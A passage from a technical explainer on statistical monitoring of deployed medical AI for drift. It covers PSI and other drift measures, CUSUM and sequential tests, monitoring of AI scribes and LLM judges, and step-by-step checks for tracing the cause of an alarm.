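|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 50% | 46% | 0.0033 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
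| 0.4 to 0.6 | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 8% | 9% | 0.0012 |
| 0.8 and above (flagged) | 10% | 13% | 0.0079 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0124 |

The usual PSI cut-offs come from banking, where lenders check whether new loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, attribute them to Lewis. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. By these cut-offs, the example shows no substantial change, although the AI flags 30% more patients than it used to. A PSI calculated only from the split between flagged and unflagged cases would not reach 0.1 until the flag rate reached about 21%, which would take nearly five years at 0.2 percentage points a month.

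Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people use these cut-offs without reference to error rates. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces a PSI above zero, and its average size depends on the number of bands and cases. With ten bands and 100 cases per group, the average is about 0.18, and nearly one comparison in five exceeds 0.25. With 10,000 cases per group, the average is about 0.002. The same cut-off therefore produces false alarms at a small clinic and misses real changes at a large one. In the example, if the baseline held 10,000 scores, any PSI above about 0.010 would be significant at the 5% level, so 0.0124 would be a detectable change.

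Each measure has its own blind spots:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is weak at the extremes, where the flags usually are. In the example D is 0.04, just short of the 0.045 needed with the same 10,000 baseline scores. If an AI stopped flagging a finding it used to flag in 1% of images, D could be as small as 0.01, which takes about 18,500 new images to detect even with a perfectly known baseline. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends the Anderson–Darling test for changes in rare events.
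- The PSI ignores the order of the bands, so a move to the next band counts the same as a move across the whole scale. It also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period and not in the other, which a single stray score can cause.
- An EWMA follows only the number the hospital gives it, such as the flag rate or the average score. It also dilutes a single bad month. Starting from the baseline, with its limits settled, a rise has to be 4.7 points to trigger an alarm at once, compared with 2.85 on the simple chart.

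### Significant but trivial differences

In a large enough sample, almost any difference is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank that samples 100,000 customers and finds that the share who are male has gone from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a bank using the usual significance threshold would declare its population unstable.

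They suggest reporting an effect size, which does not depend on the number of cases:

γ = |P − q| / √(q(1 − q))

For the bank's customers, γ is 0.01. General rules for the smallest γ of practical importance suit medical AI badly. One such rule sets it at 0.3, but in the slow-drift example γ is only 0.1 after 15 months, and the flag rate would have to reach 19% before γ reached 0.3. A hospital is better off basing the limit on its own work, such as the number of extra recalls it can accept.

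The most useful report gives the size of the change and its uncertainty. At month 15, the clinic could report a rise of 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 5.1. A national programme with 100,000 scans might report a rise of 0.3 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.5. Both rises are statistically significant, but only the first is likely to need action.

Successive risk scores for one hospital patient are usually similar, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the sample size and will produce p-values that are much too small. Using only one score per patient, or resampling patients rather than individual scores, avoids this.

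### Testing many findings every month

A hospital that tests 20 findings every month at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a month. Even a single finding has a 46% chance of a false alarm within a year.

Real changes can get lost among false alarms. Noori and colleagues describe an Israeli hospitalisation model with 48 input features, one of which, a blood test, shifted in mid-2023. Testing all 48 each month at the 5% significance level would add two or three false alarms a month. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), monitors that checked 22 input features raised sporadic alerts before any drift began, and the alerts did not track the size of the drift. No label-free monitor reliably signalled the fall in the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor with immediate access to the correct answers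 detected the fall, but when the answers arrived a year late, it raised no alarm during the simulation.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 findings, each test uses a level of 0.25%, and the hospital can expect a false alarm about every 20 months instead of every month. However, each test needs nearly twice as many cases to have the same chance of detecting a real change. The hospital can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This is less strict and suits a hospital that can investigate several alarms and accept that a few will be false. Procedures such as SAFFRON control this rate when tests are run one after another over time.

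Rafael-Palou and colleagues used permutation tests, repeatedly shuffling the baseline and current scores to find out how large a difference chance would produce in small batches. This makes each p-value more trustworthy, but a hospital that runs a valid test at the 5% level every month will still accumulate false alarms.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Some sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital looks. A simple version for a rise from 10% to 13% uses the same likelihood ratios as the case-by-case CUSUM, but multiplies them into a running product that starts at 1 and never resets. Each flagged case multiplies it by 1.3, and each unflagged case by 0.967. If the true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

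0.10 × 1.3 + 0.90 × 0.967 = 1

The product then does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check it after every patient and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life. A CUSUM offers no such guarantee. Even one that averages 465 months between false alarms has about a 23% chance of raising at least one in ten years.

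The guarantee delays detection when drift is slow. In the worked example, the product shrinks until the flag rate passes 11.4% in month 8, and then has to make up for that decline. Ignoring noise, it reaches 20 in month 15, six months after the CUSUM's alarm. The guarantee also depends on a correct baseline and independent patients, and it can fail during an ordinary winter.

Badea and colleagues cite a more elaborate method by Amoukou and colleagues, which trains a second model to estimate which predictions are wrong, then monitors the share of suspected errors while limiting false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true answers with many estimated ones. Without any true answers, a method can guarantee its false-alarm rate only by making assumptions about how well the model's probabilities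 match reality. The demonstrations covered image classification, language models and telecommunications, but did not include a working hospital.

### Should monitoring be formal hypothesis testing?

Dolin, Li and colleagues argued in 2025, in the position paper that recommends the Anderson–Darling test, that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of formal hypothesis tests. They cite a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and describe current practice as manual, sporadic and reactive. Their first test asks whether the data have changed:

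H₀: p₀ = p₁

where p₀ and p₁ are the distributions before and after deployment. If they have, a second test asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M is a measure such as accuracy. The case for this approach is that the hospital states its error rates in advance, anyone can repeat the analysis, and regulators can audit it. Dolin and colleagues consider Bayesian change-point detection, which calculates the probability that a change has occurred, but object that it needs reliable prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have.

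One objection to the first test is that its null hypothesis is almost never true. The patient population always changes a little, and it changes a lot every flu season, so a hospital with enough data will keep rejecting H₀ for harmless reasons. Merkow and colleagues found that, on their X-rays, p-values from two common methods fluctuated and regularly crossed the alarm threshold when no substantial shift had occurred. They recommend tracking the size of the difference instead.

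The second test avoids the problem by including a tolerated margin, but it needs correct answers, which are usually missing. A hospital could instead apply a margin to the outputs and test whether the flag rate has risen by more than, say, 2 percentage points. This makes alarms over trivial changes unlikely, but detection is slow. If the rate has risen from 10% to 13%, a one-sided 5% test needs about 6,700 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the rise exceeds 2 points.

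Dolin and colleagues' tests also assume that patients within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, which is doubtful in a hospital. They criticise a rival family of methods, based on conformal prediction, for the similarly doubtful assumption that the order of the patients does not matter. They also list detecting gradual decline as an open problem. Formal testing is therefore a good way to fix and document a false-alarm rate, but for slow drift a hospital still needs a method that accumulates evidence over time.

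### CheXstray and its successors

The preference for effect sizes goes back to an early monitoring system for medical images. In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) fed a model Spanish chest X-rays from 2014 in date order, as if they were arriving live, and compared each 30-day window with X-rays from 2013. They used Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for quantities such as age and model scores, and chi-square tests for categories such as sex. They kept the test statistics but discarded the p-values as too noisy. They combined the statistics into one number, giving more weight to those that had tracked the model's accuracy.

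The combined number fell when accuracy fell. Adding side-view X-rays, which the model had not learned to read, lowered the AUC from above 0.90 to about 0.85 and the combined number to about −4. With side views alone, the figures were about 0.75 and −8. But every change was artificial and abrupt, so the experiments did not test slow drift. Kore and colleagues later found that a real change in the X-rays barely moved the average AUC, which weakened the case for using such a number in place of accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applied control charts to similar problems, including a change from adult to child X-rays.

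Merkow and colleagues replaced CheXstray's tests with distances. For model scores they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. In the PSI example, this distance is about 0.03. They subtracted the distance expected between two random samples of the same size drawn from the reference period, so that a month with few patients would not look like drift. Several of them work for Microsoft and have applied for a patent on this kind of monitoring.

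Their study covered 90,581 chest X-ray examinations. They set the alarm threshold in advance at 10 standard deviations, using an inequality that limits false alarms to 1% of windows whatever the shape of the distribution. So even this effect-size method depends on a false-alarm rate for its threshold. The method raised no false alarms before Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020, and it raised an alarm about 27 days later. Much of that delay came from the 30-day window, which at first still contained mostly older X-rays.

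Above the threshold, accuracy became less predictable. The AUC for cardiomegaly was within its normal range in 71% of windows below the threshold but in only 5% of those above it. The AUC for lung opacity rose above its normal range, while the AUC for collapsed lung stayed within range throughout. This evidence is weaker than 713 independent daily windows would provide. The windows overlap, and almost all the high readings came after March 2020, so the study essentially compares the periods before and after one event.

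The threshold is also poorly suited to gradual drift. In the worked example, the flag rate would have to rise by 9.5 points to reach 10 standard deviations, which would take four years.

### Separating drift from the seasons

Seasonal changes can hide a drift or be mistaken for one. In the earlier pneumonia example, the flag rate rises from 13.2% to 16.4% in winter. With 1,000 X-rays a month, this increase is three standard deviations, so a simple chart with a summer baseline would raise an alarm in about half of winter months.

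Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes any seasonal pattern that repeats exactly each year. The slow drift then appears as a difference of 2.4 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to stand out in one month. Comparing whole years raises the difference to 5.6 standard errors, but the drift must continue for two years first. A hospital with several years of records can do better by estimating the normal rate for each calendar month and running a CUSUM on the deviations. An unusually mild or severe winter can still trigger an alarm.

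| Change | Sign in the outputs | Best tool | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift | A step on one date that persists, often on one machine | Case-by-case CUSUM for each machine | Days for a large jump, weeks or months for a small one |
| Gradual drift | Movement in one direction, with each step smaller than normal variation | CUSUM or EWMA against a fixed baseline | Several months to more than a year |
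| Seasonal change | A rise and fall at the same time each year | Comparison with the same months in earlier years | At least a year of records to recognise the pattern |

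## Monitoring systems that write text

Every chart described so far needs a number from each case, but some systems produce text. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts a clinical note of several hundred words. Other systems summarise hospital stays, draft replies to patients or write radiology reports. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a neural network that generates text.

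Two correct drafts can share almost no wording, and changing one word can reverse a draft's meaning. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave an example in workshop slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice* in April 2026. A doctor decided to stop a patient's tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote that the patient should continue taking the drug.

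A hospital therefore has to measure something about each text first, then chart the measurements as it would a flag rate or an average score. The measuring method has to stay the same, because a change in the method looks just like a change in the system.

### Counting what the text contains

Length is the easiest property of text to measure. Yazdany's slides show the mean progress note at UCSF growing from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, or about 5%. If note lengths have a standard deviation of 2,800 characters, a test of the mean needs about 800 notes to detect a change that small.

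Length can also reveal drafts that stop partway or repeat themselves. Another speaker at the workshop showed AI text listing dozens of vehicles, from a kayak to a cable car, that a patient could climb in and out of without leg pain. Charting the share of notes that are unusually long or short is a better way to detect such drafts than charting the average length, which rises by only 0.9% if one note in 1,000 is ten times the normal length.

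Hospitals should count empty outputs along with other failed runs. Refusals are harder to count because they look like completed outputs unless the software searches for typical refusal phrases. Automatic retries can also hide failures. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied Hyperscribe, a scribe made by the company that employs several of them. In their experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit an error, but retries fixed most of these and 99.6% of attempts eventually succeeded. If the error rate doubled and retries worked as well as before, completion would fall only to about 99.2%, so the rate of first-attempt errors is a better early sign of trouble than the completion rate.

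A hospital can monitor the rate at which notes mention each drug or diagnosis in the same way as the flag rate for a single X-ray finding. If 3% of notes normally mention warfarin and a new model halves that rate, the hospital needs about 850 notes to detect the drop. But a note can mention a condition the patient doesn't have or a drug the patient doesn't take. "No chest pain" counts as a mention of chest pain, and the tacrolimus note would count the same whether it said to stop or continue the drug.

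The hospital can solve part of this problem by extracting structured fields from each note, such as the drug, its dose and whether to start, stop or continue it. It can then chart the share of drugs marked "stop" and compare each note with the prescriptions in the record. That comparison could catch the single tacrolimus error, which would not show up in a chart of totals.

A language model often does the extracting, and its supplier may change it without notice. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) took precautions by having their extractor handle each note separately and answer one question at a time. They also repeated failed queries instead of filling in a default answer, because the failure rate could change over time.

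### Embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Zhou and colleagues used lists of 384 numbers. A monitor can then track how far new notes lie from baseline notes, for example by

distance = 1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

where a and b are two embeddings. The distance is zero when they point in the same direction.

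Embeddings can reveal a broad change that nobody thought to look for, such as a new writing style. They are poor at detecting one wrong word in a long note, and an alarm based on them doesn't show what changed.

### How much clinicians edit

Clinicians usually correct a draft before signing it, and the size of their corrections may indicate the draft's quality. The measured size depends on the formula. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* divides the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final note. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* divides the number of characters changed by the length of the longer text. If a doctor cuts a 400-word draft to 200 words, the first formula gives 100% edited and the second about 50%.

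Doctors also differ widely in how much they edit. In the first of those studies, a pilot with 31 physicians, the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If nine doctors each change 9% of words and a tenth doctor changes 69%, the average is 15%, and it falls to 9% when the tenth doctor goes on holiday. Charting each doctor separately avoids this problem but requires complete data. The pilot's vendor could supply note-level figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes, so a hospital should keep its own copies of both the draft and the signed version.

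The amount of editing can rise or fall without any change in the quality of the drafts. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 encounters from a commercial scribe. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change based on information the model never had, such as something the doctor observed but did not say aloud. All of them have ties to Abridge, a scribe vendor. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a few doctors admitted that they sometimes skipped minor corrections when an AI-written reply seemed good enough. A sudden change on one date in how much the same doctors edit is still worth investigating.

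### Why these systems shift suddenly

The supplier may replace the model without the hospital finding out, because a hospital often buys its scribe from one company, which rents the language model from another. When UCSF's scribe vendor updated its model on 25 February 2026, it disclosed little beyond the date. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* said they noticed an upgrade because the drafts had become more formal and repeated diagnoses less often. Those changes were welcome, but *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* found that some general-purpose commercial services had become worse without any announcement.

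The vendor or hospital may also change the prompt, the instructions that tell the model how to write. Adding "list only active problems" could make the model suddenly leave most past diagnoses out of its notes.

Finally, the hospital may change the model's input. If a new record template moves allergies to a different field, the model may stop finding them. Duke University's health system deliberately made such a change to Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.7% of tasks in May 2026 searched the patient's whole record. By July, Duke had replaced that option with a two-year window. A diagnosis recorded only in 2019 would then disappear from new summaries, although the model and its instructions were the same.

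### Pinned versions and fixed test cases

A pinned version is a specific release of a model that the supplier keeps available unchanged. Pinning lets the hospital or vendor choose when to switch, at least until the supplier retires the old release. The prompt and the record template can still change, so the log should store the model, prompt and template versions with every draft.

Before switching to a new version, the hospital can run a fixed set of test cases, such as 200 recorded consultations, through both the old and new versions. Because the hospital knows what the patient said in each recording, it can detect omissions, such as a missing allergy, that would not be apparent from a live note alone. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same recording can produce different drafts, and the hospital needs to run each case several times to measure the normal variation.

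Shah and colleagues ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, with ten notes per case, and scored the notes against criteria written by clinicians. The median score stayed between 83% and 84% through the first four versions, which differed mainly in prompts and software design. It jumped to 94.7% in the fifth, when newer language models replaced the old ones. Switching to a worse model could presumably lower the score just as abruptly. Each version cost about $3,600 to test, but writing and checking the criteria took clinicians 919 hours.

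Replaying stored inputs reveals a template change only if the replay runs through a copy of the live record system, because the stored inputs keep the old template. Replay is also largely unproven as a warning system for patient-facing chatbots. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* tested a fixed set of questions on ChatGPT, but only in a single session, so it could not show whether the questions would detect an update.

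### When a second model grades the text

These counts don't measure whether a note is complete and safe. Clinicians can judge that, but there can be too many notes for them to review. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week. Vendors and hospitals therefore use an AI judge, a second model that grades each text against written criteria. They can track the share of notes that pass on a control chart, like any flag rate.

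Judges are bad at noticing omissions, such as a scribe leaving out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at distinguishing a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Checking each fact in the transcript against the note helped only partly.

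High agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. If clinicians rate 5 of 100 notes unsafe, a judge that passes all 5 and fails 5 safe notes still agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes, but its sensitivity for unsafe notes is zero.

The judge can also change. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. On a chart, that would look like a serious fault in the scribes, even though the notes had not changed.

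Replacing the judge's model can change its scores in stranger ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models grade machine-learning research proposals. One new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Another gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. They suggest doing about 200 regradings of known cases before relying on a new judge. If all scores have moved together, the user can recalibrate them. If the ranking has changed, the old cases need regrading, and if nearly every case gets the same score, the new judge is unusable.

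To detect such changes, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend regularly regrading a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. The quantity to chart is

gap = judge's current grade − clinicians' original grade

The cases and the clinicians' grades never change, so a lasting shift in the gap must come from the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this idea on general chatbot answers and text summaries. One monitor tracked the judge's grades of new outputs, and another tracked the gap on fixed cases. The method attributed the change to the judge if the gap monitor raised an alarm before the grade monitor or soon after it, and to the system if only the grade monitor raised one.

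When Li silently swapped one judge model for another, the method correctly identified a judge change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new case, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. The method's performance on clinical notes is untested.

Fixed cases can't show whether the judge still suits current patients. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift to include a loss of agreement with people caused only by a change in the cases. Suppose a hospital validates a judge on adult notes and then introduces the scribe in its children's clinics, where many doses depend on weight. The judge's grades on the adult test cases stay the same while it passes wrong doses for children. To find these errors, clinicians would have to review a fresh random sample of notes, including ones the judge passed.

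That review needs a fair number of notes. If clinicians check 50 notes that the judge passed and find no serious omission, the true rate of such omissions could still be as high as about 6%. With 300 notes, the upper limit falls to 1%. The reviewers should not see the judge's grade first, because it could sway them. They may also disagree with each other. Three urologists who reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations reached only slight to fair agreement on which warnings mattered.

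Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using a CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. An alarm could mean that the judge, the scribe or the patients have changed, so it should prompt a review of all three. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests a simpler rule, which is to hold a formal review when clinicians override more than 15% of the judge's decisions. With 50 decisions a month and a steady override rate of 10%, chance alone would trigger that review about one month in eight. Neither paper tests its rule in a hospital.

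### What hospitals have published

Few studies have monitored a clinical text system in use and reported the results. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, found that makers of monitoring tools for generative AI often report that their tools have been adopted but give no formal evaluation of them.

Zhou and colleagues at UCSF ran the most direct test. They compared drafts with signed notes from the rheumatology department, using 300 notes from the 60 days before the February 2026 update and 190 from the 60 days after. Some of their monitors tracked a fixed measure of distance. Others learned what to track as notes arrived, either from embeddings or from yes/no questions that a language model generated and answered. All the learning monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones.

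Embeddings detected the update sooner than questions did, probably because it had reorganised the whole draft. But the staff who run UCSF's AI systems found the questions more useful, because the answers showed what had changed.

| Question about the draft or the edit | Before update | After update |
|---|---|---|
| Does the draft contain unneeded non-clinical information? | 93% | 60% |
| Does the draft omit or misstate medication, treatment or procedure details? | 59% | 43% |
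| Does the edit correct or improve diagnostic information? | 38% | 59% |

Many rheumatologists also reported tidier notes and more precise medication details. The rise in diagnostic corrections could mean that the new drafts contained more diagnostic errors, or that doctors had more time to correct the diagnosis because they had less clutter to delete.

A simple test of the first question would need about 8 notes to detect the change, which this department produces in two to three days. The second would need about 75 notes, or more than three weeks' worth. Both figures are optimistic because the software chose these questions using notes written after the update. The researchers also knew the update's date and drew notes at random from each period, which removes any gradual trend. They measured false alarms on restaurant reviews and bird photographs, but not on scribe notes.

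Less has been published about quality in larger deployments. Yeh and colleagues analysed 80,465 Scout tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. They reported use, cost and response times, but did not re-evaluate the answers. A manual check of 187 of Scout's claims in an earlier trial had found none fabricated.

User complaints are another possible signal, but a sparse one. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined 50,123 scribe encounters at a large US hospital system over 16 months. Doctors left written comments on 467 of them (0.93%). Medication errors accounted for 72 comments, or between four and five a month. A doubling to nine in one month would be only weak evidence of a fault, since chance alone would produce nine or more about once every two years. The count also depends heavily on a few doctors, since 415 of the 470 left no comments and one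 wrote 151 of the 467. If that doctor left, complaints would fall by about a third even if the scribe had not improved.

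## Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm shows a hospital which way the AI's output has shifted and roughly when. In the screening example, 1% of women have cancer, the AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the flag rate is 10.8%. A rise in the flag rate to 20.7% could come from a fall in specificity to 80%, a rise in prevalence to about 13%, or a fault in the log. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the hospital should find the cause before it adjusts the AI.

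*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes how to trace a shift from its symptom back to its source, using the example of a model that ranks sales promotions. A team first finds the part of the system where the change appears, then checks whether the cause lies inside that part, such as a failed data job, or in the outside world. A hospital can do the same, starting with checks that take minutes and ending with those that need clinicians' time.

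| Check | If something has changed | If nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness of the data | Lost or duplicated results may explain the alarm | The outputs themselves have changed |
| 2. Versions at the date of the shift | The hospital has a suspect, but no proof | An unannounced change is still possible |
| 3. Split by site, machine and software | If one machine differs, its images or its patients are the likely cause | The cause is probably something all the machines share |
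| 4. Case mix | The hospital can calculate how much of the rise it explains | Patients may still differ in ways nobody recorded |
| 5. Replay of stored cases | The AI or the software around it has changed | The cause lies in the new images or patients |
| 6. Inputs against the baseline | The images or patients differ, and unusual cases may show how | The test may have missed the relevant difference |
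| 7. Clinicians' review of flags | Many correct flags point to more disease | Few correct flags point to more false positives |

### Checks that need only records

The hospital should first compare the number of results in the log with the number of women examined. If unflagged results stopped reaching the log, the flag rate would rise even though the AI was working normally. For the rate to rise from 10.8% to 20.7%, the log would have to lose about 478 of every 1,000 results, all unflagged, which the comparison would reveal. If the software instead recorded every flagged examination twice, the flag rate would rise to 19.5%.

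At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues saw the weekly runs of a prostate algorithm fall to zero. They had traced a problem with an MRI algorithm to a renamed image series, but ruled that out here because the scanners were still producing images with the expected labels. A change in the technical architecture had stopped the images from reaching the algorithm. The team also traced a sudden peak in radiologists' responses to another algorithm to one new user, who had been responding to the wrong algorithm's results.

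The cause may lie with any of several parties. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, most technical defects were incomplete image analyses. Contributing factors included the configuration of mammography units, technicians' examination settings, faults in the image archive and errors by the AI's developer.

The next step is to check what else changed around the date of the shift. The AI's version number reflects only some of these changes. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, data interfaces, thresholds, software dependencies and the deployment environment as things that can alter what the user sees.

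The search for a cause should go back well before the alarm. Clalit Health Services, which runs the Israeli hospitalisation model mentioned earlier, detected the shift in a blood test called LDH in mid-2023, but Noori and colleagues report that Clalit had switched to a new test kit in March. The recorded values changed gradually, presumably because each patient's old result stayed in the record until the next test.

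A matching date can also be a coincidence. If a hospital group records 24 software and equipment changes a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a week of any given date is about 63%. The match is much stronger evidence if the change affected only some machines and the flag rate rose only on those.

The hospital should next split the data, for example by machine. Suppose the screening programme has four equally busy machines. If all four now flag about 20.7% of women, the likely causes are things they share, such as the AI version, the threshold, the image archive or the population. If three still flag 10.8%, the fourth must be flagging about 50%, and the hospital can focus on that machine and the women it examines. The mammography upgrades in Aberdeen produced this kind of pattern.

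An association with a machine can still be misleading. Cook and colleagues had a model for outlining arteries in the head and neck that often failed to produce any output. Each failure looked unique when staff reported it, but an annual review linked many of them to new photon-counting CT scanners. The model worked on some scans from these scanners, but failed on the large images and thin slices that they often produce. While developing a new model, the team stopped sending the old one any images that were larger than 512 × 512 pixels or had slices thinner than 0.5 mm. Excluding the scanners entirely would also have excluded usable scans.

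For case mix, the hospital can calculate what the flag rate should be if only the patients had changed. Suppose the AI normally flags 20% of women at their first screen and 8.5% of the others, and first screens make up 20% of examinations. This gives the usual rate of 10.8%. If first screens rise to 40%, the expected rate is

0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 8.5% = 13.1%

The change in case mix explains 2.3 of the 9.9 extra percentage points. Even if every woman were attending for the first time, the rate would reach only 20%, so first screens cannot explain the whole increase. The calculation covers only what the hospital records, so it would miss a change in how many women of the same age and referral route have cancer.

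### Replaying stored cases

The hospital can check whether the AI itself has changed by keeping a fixed set of, say, 200 examinations with their original scores and running them through the live system again. An AI that reads images normally gives the same image the same score, apart from rounding, so even one clearly different score shows, without a statistical test, that something in the software has changed.

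What a replay tests depends on where the stored images enter the system. If the hospital sends them from the image archive, the replay tests the routing, preprocessing, AI and threshold. Feeding already prepared images directly to the AI skips the routing and preprocessing. If the scores change in the replay from the archive but not in the direct one, the fault is in the routing or preprocessing.

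Replaying stored images through the AI cannot detect a fault in new images. In Aberdeen, images stored before the upgrades would have given the same scores as before, because the AI had not changed. That result would still have helped by suggesting that the cause lay in the mammography machines or the women screened. If a machine keeps the raw data from each exposure, an engineer may be able to process the same exposures with the old and new software and compare the AI's scores, which tests the upgrade on the same women.

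A similar comparison can measure the effect of a known fault. Noori and colleagues ran the Clalit model on past data at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new LDH kit. Both runs used the same patients, so any difference came from the kit. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that existing methods for explaining a change in performance do not explicitly separate changes in the population from changes in data processing, although both can affect the same inputs. It proposes testing the two jointly.

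Investigators cannot find the cause of an alarm this way if the hospital has deleted the data. Luis and colleagues could not re-analyse the inputs or AI outputs from one of their two sites because the platform kept the raw data for only 30 days. A 30-day limit would also have been too short at Clalit, where the kit changed months before the monitor detected the shift.

### Comparing the inputs with the baseline

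If the replay shows that the AI is unchanged, the new inputs must differ from the old ones in a way that affects the scores, but simple measurements may not reveal how. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) reports that average brightness, the spread of brightness, and texture were not enough even to tell chest X-rays from other types of image. Features from a neural network separated them with 99.5% accuracy. In a simulation with 100 X-rays a day, the paper's method took no more than two days to detect a rise in the share of wrong images from 0–1% to 3–5%.

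Looking at the unusual images can reveal the cause directly. Luis and colleagues' input monitor picked out 78 of 898 chest X-rays, and about 90% of those had quality problems. Poor positioning was the most common, followed by implants or medical devices and image artefacts. In the screening example, a radiographer who looked at 20 of the most unusual mammograms might recognise a processing fault at once. But the most unusual images may have nothing to do with the extra flags, so the hospital should check whether the AI flagged them more often than the rest.

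### Reviewing a sample of flags

Clinicians can often separate more disease from more false positives by reviewing surprisingly few cases. The share of flagged women who have cancer is

prevalence × sensitivity ÷ flag rate

| Cause of the rise to 20.7% | Flagged women with cancer | Expected in 30 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity fell to 80% | 4.3% | 1.3 |
| Covariate shift (more women with suspicious-looking images) | 8.3% | 2.5 |
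| Prevalence rose to 13% | 58% | 17.4 |

A random sample of 30 flags is more than enough to tell a fall in specificity from a rise in prevalence, because it should contain about 1 cancer in the first case and 17 in the second. If the hospital concluded that prevalence had risen when it found at least 8 cancers, it would be wrong less than once in 1,000 times under either explanation. If it checked only 10 flags and required at least 3 cancers, it would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Telling the fall in specificity from the covariate shift is much harder and would take roughly 300 flags.

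These figures assume that the reviewers know who has cancer, but biopsy results take time and a second look at a mammogram cannot confirm a diagnosis. Suppose a radiologist recognises 85% of the cancers and wrongly suspects cancer in 5% of the healthy women. The radiologist would find 2 or 3 of the 30 flagged mammograms suspicious if specificity had fallen and about 15 if prevalence had risen. The gap is still wide, although radiologists may wrongly suspect cancer in more than 5% of the healthy women the AI flags, because images that mislead the AI may also mislead radiologists.

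When reviewers check flags the AI raised after an alarm, the hospital should include flags from before it, without telling the reviewers which are which. Otherwise, a change of reviewer can look like a change in the AI. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, the clinical assessment score fell in months 15 and 16 because a different expert had taken over the reviews.

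Flagged cases alone cannot show how much disease the AI is missing. Consider two programmes that each screen 10,000 women:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 100 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 45% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | 1,980 | 1,960 |
| Missed cancers | 10 | 110 |

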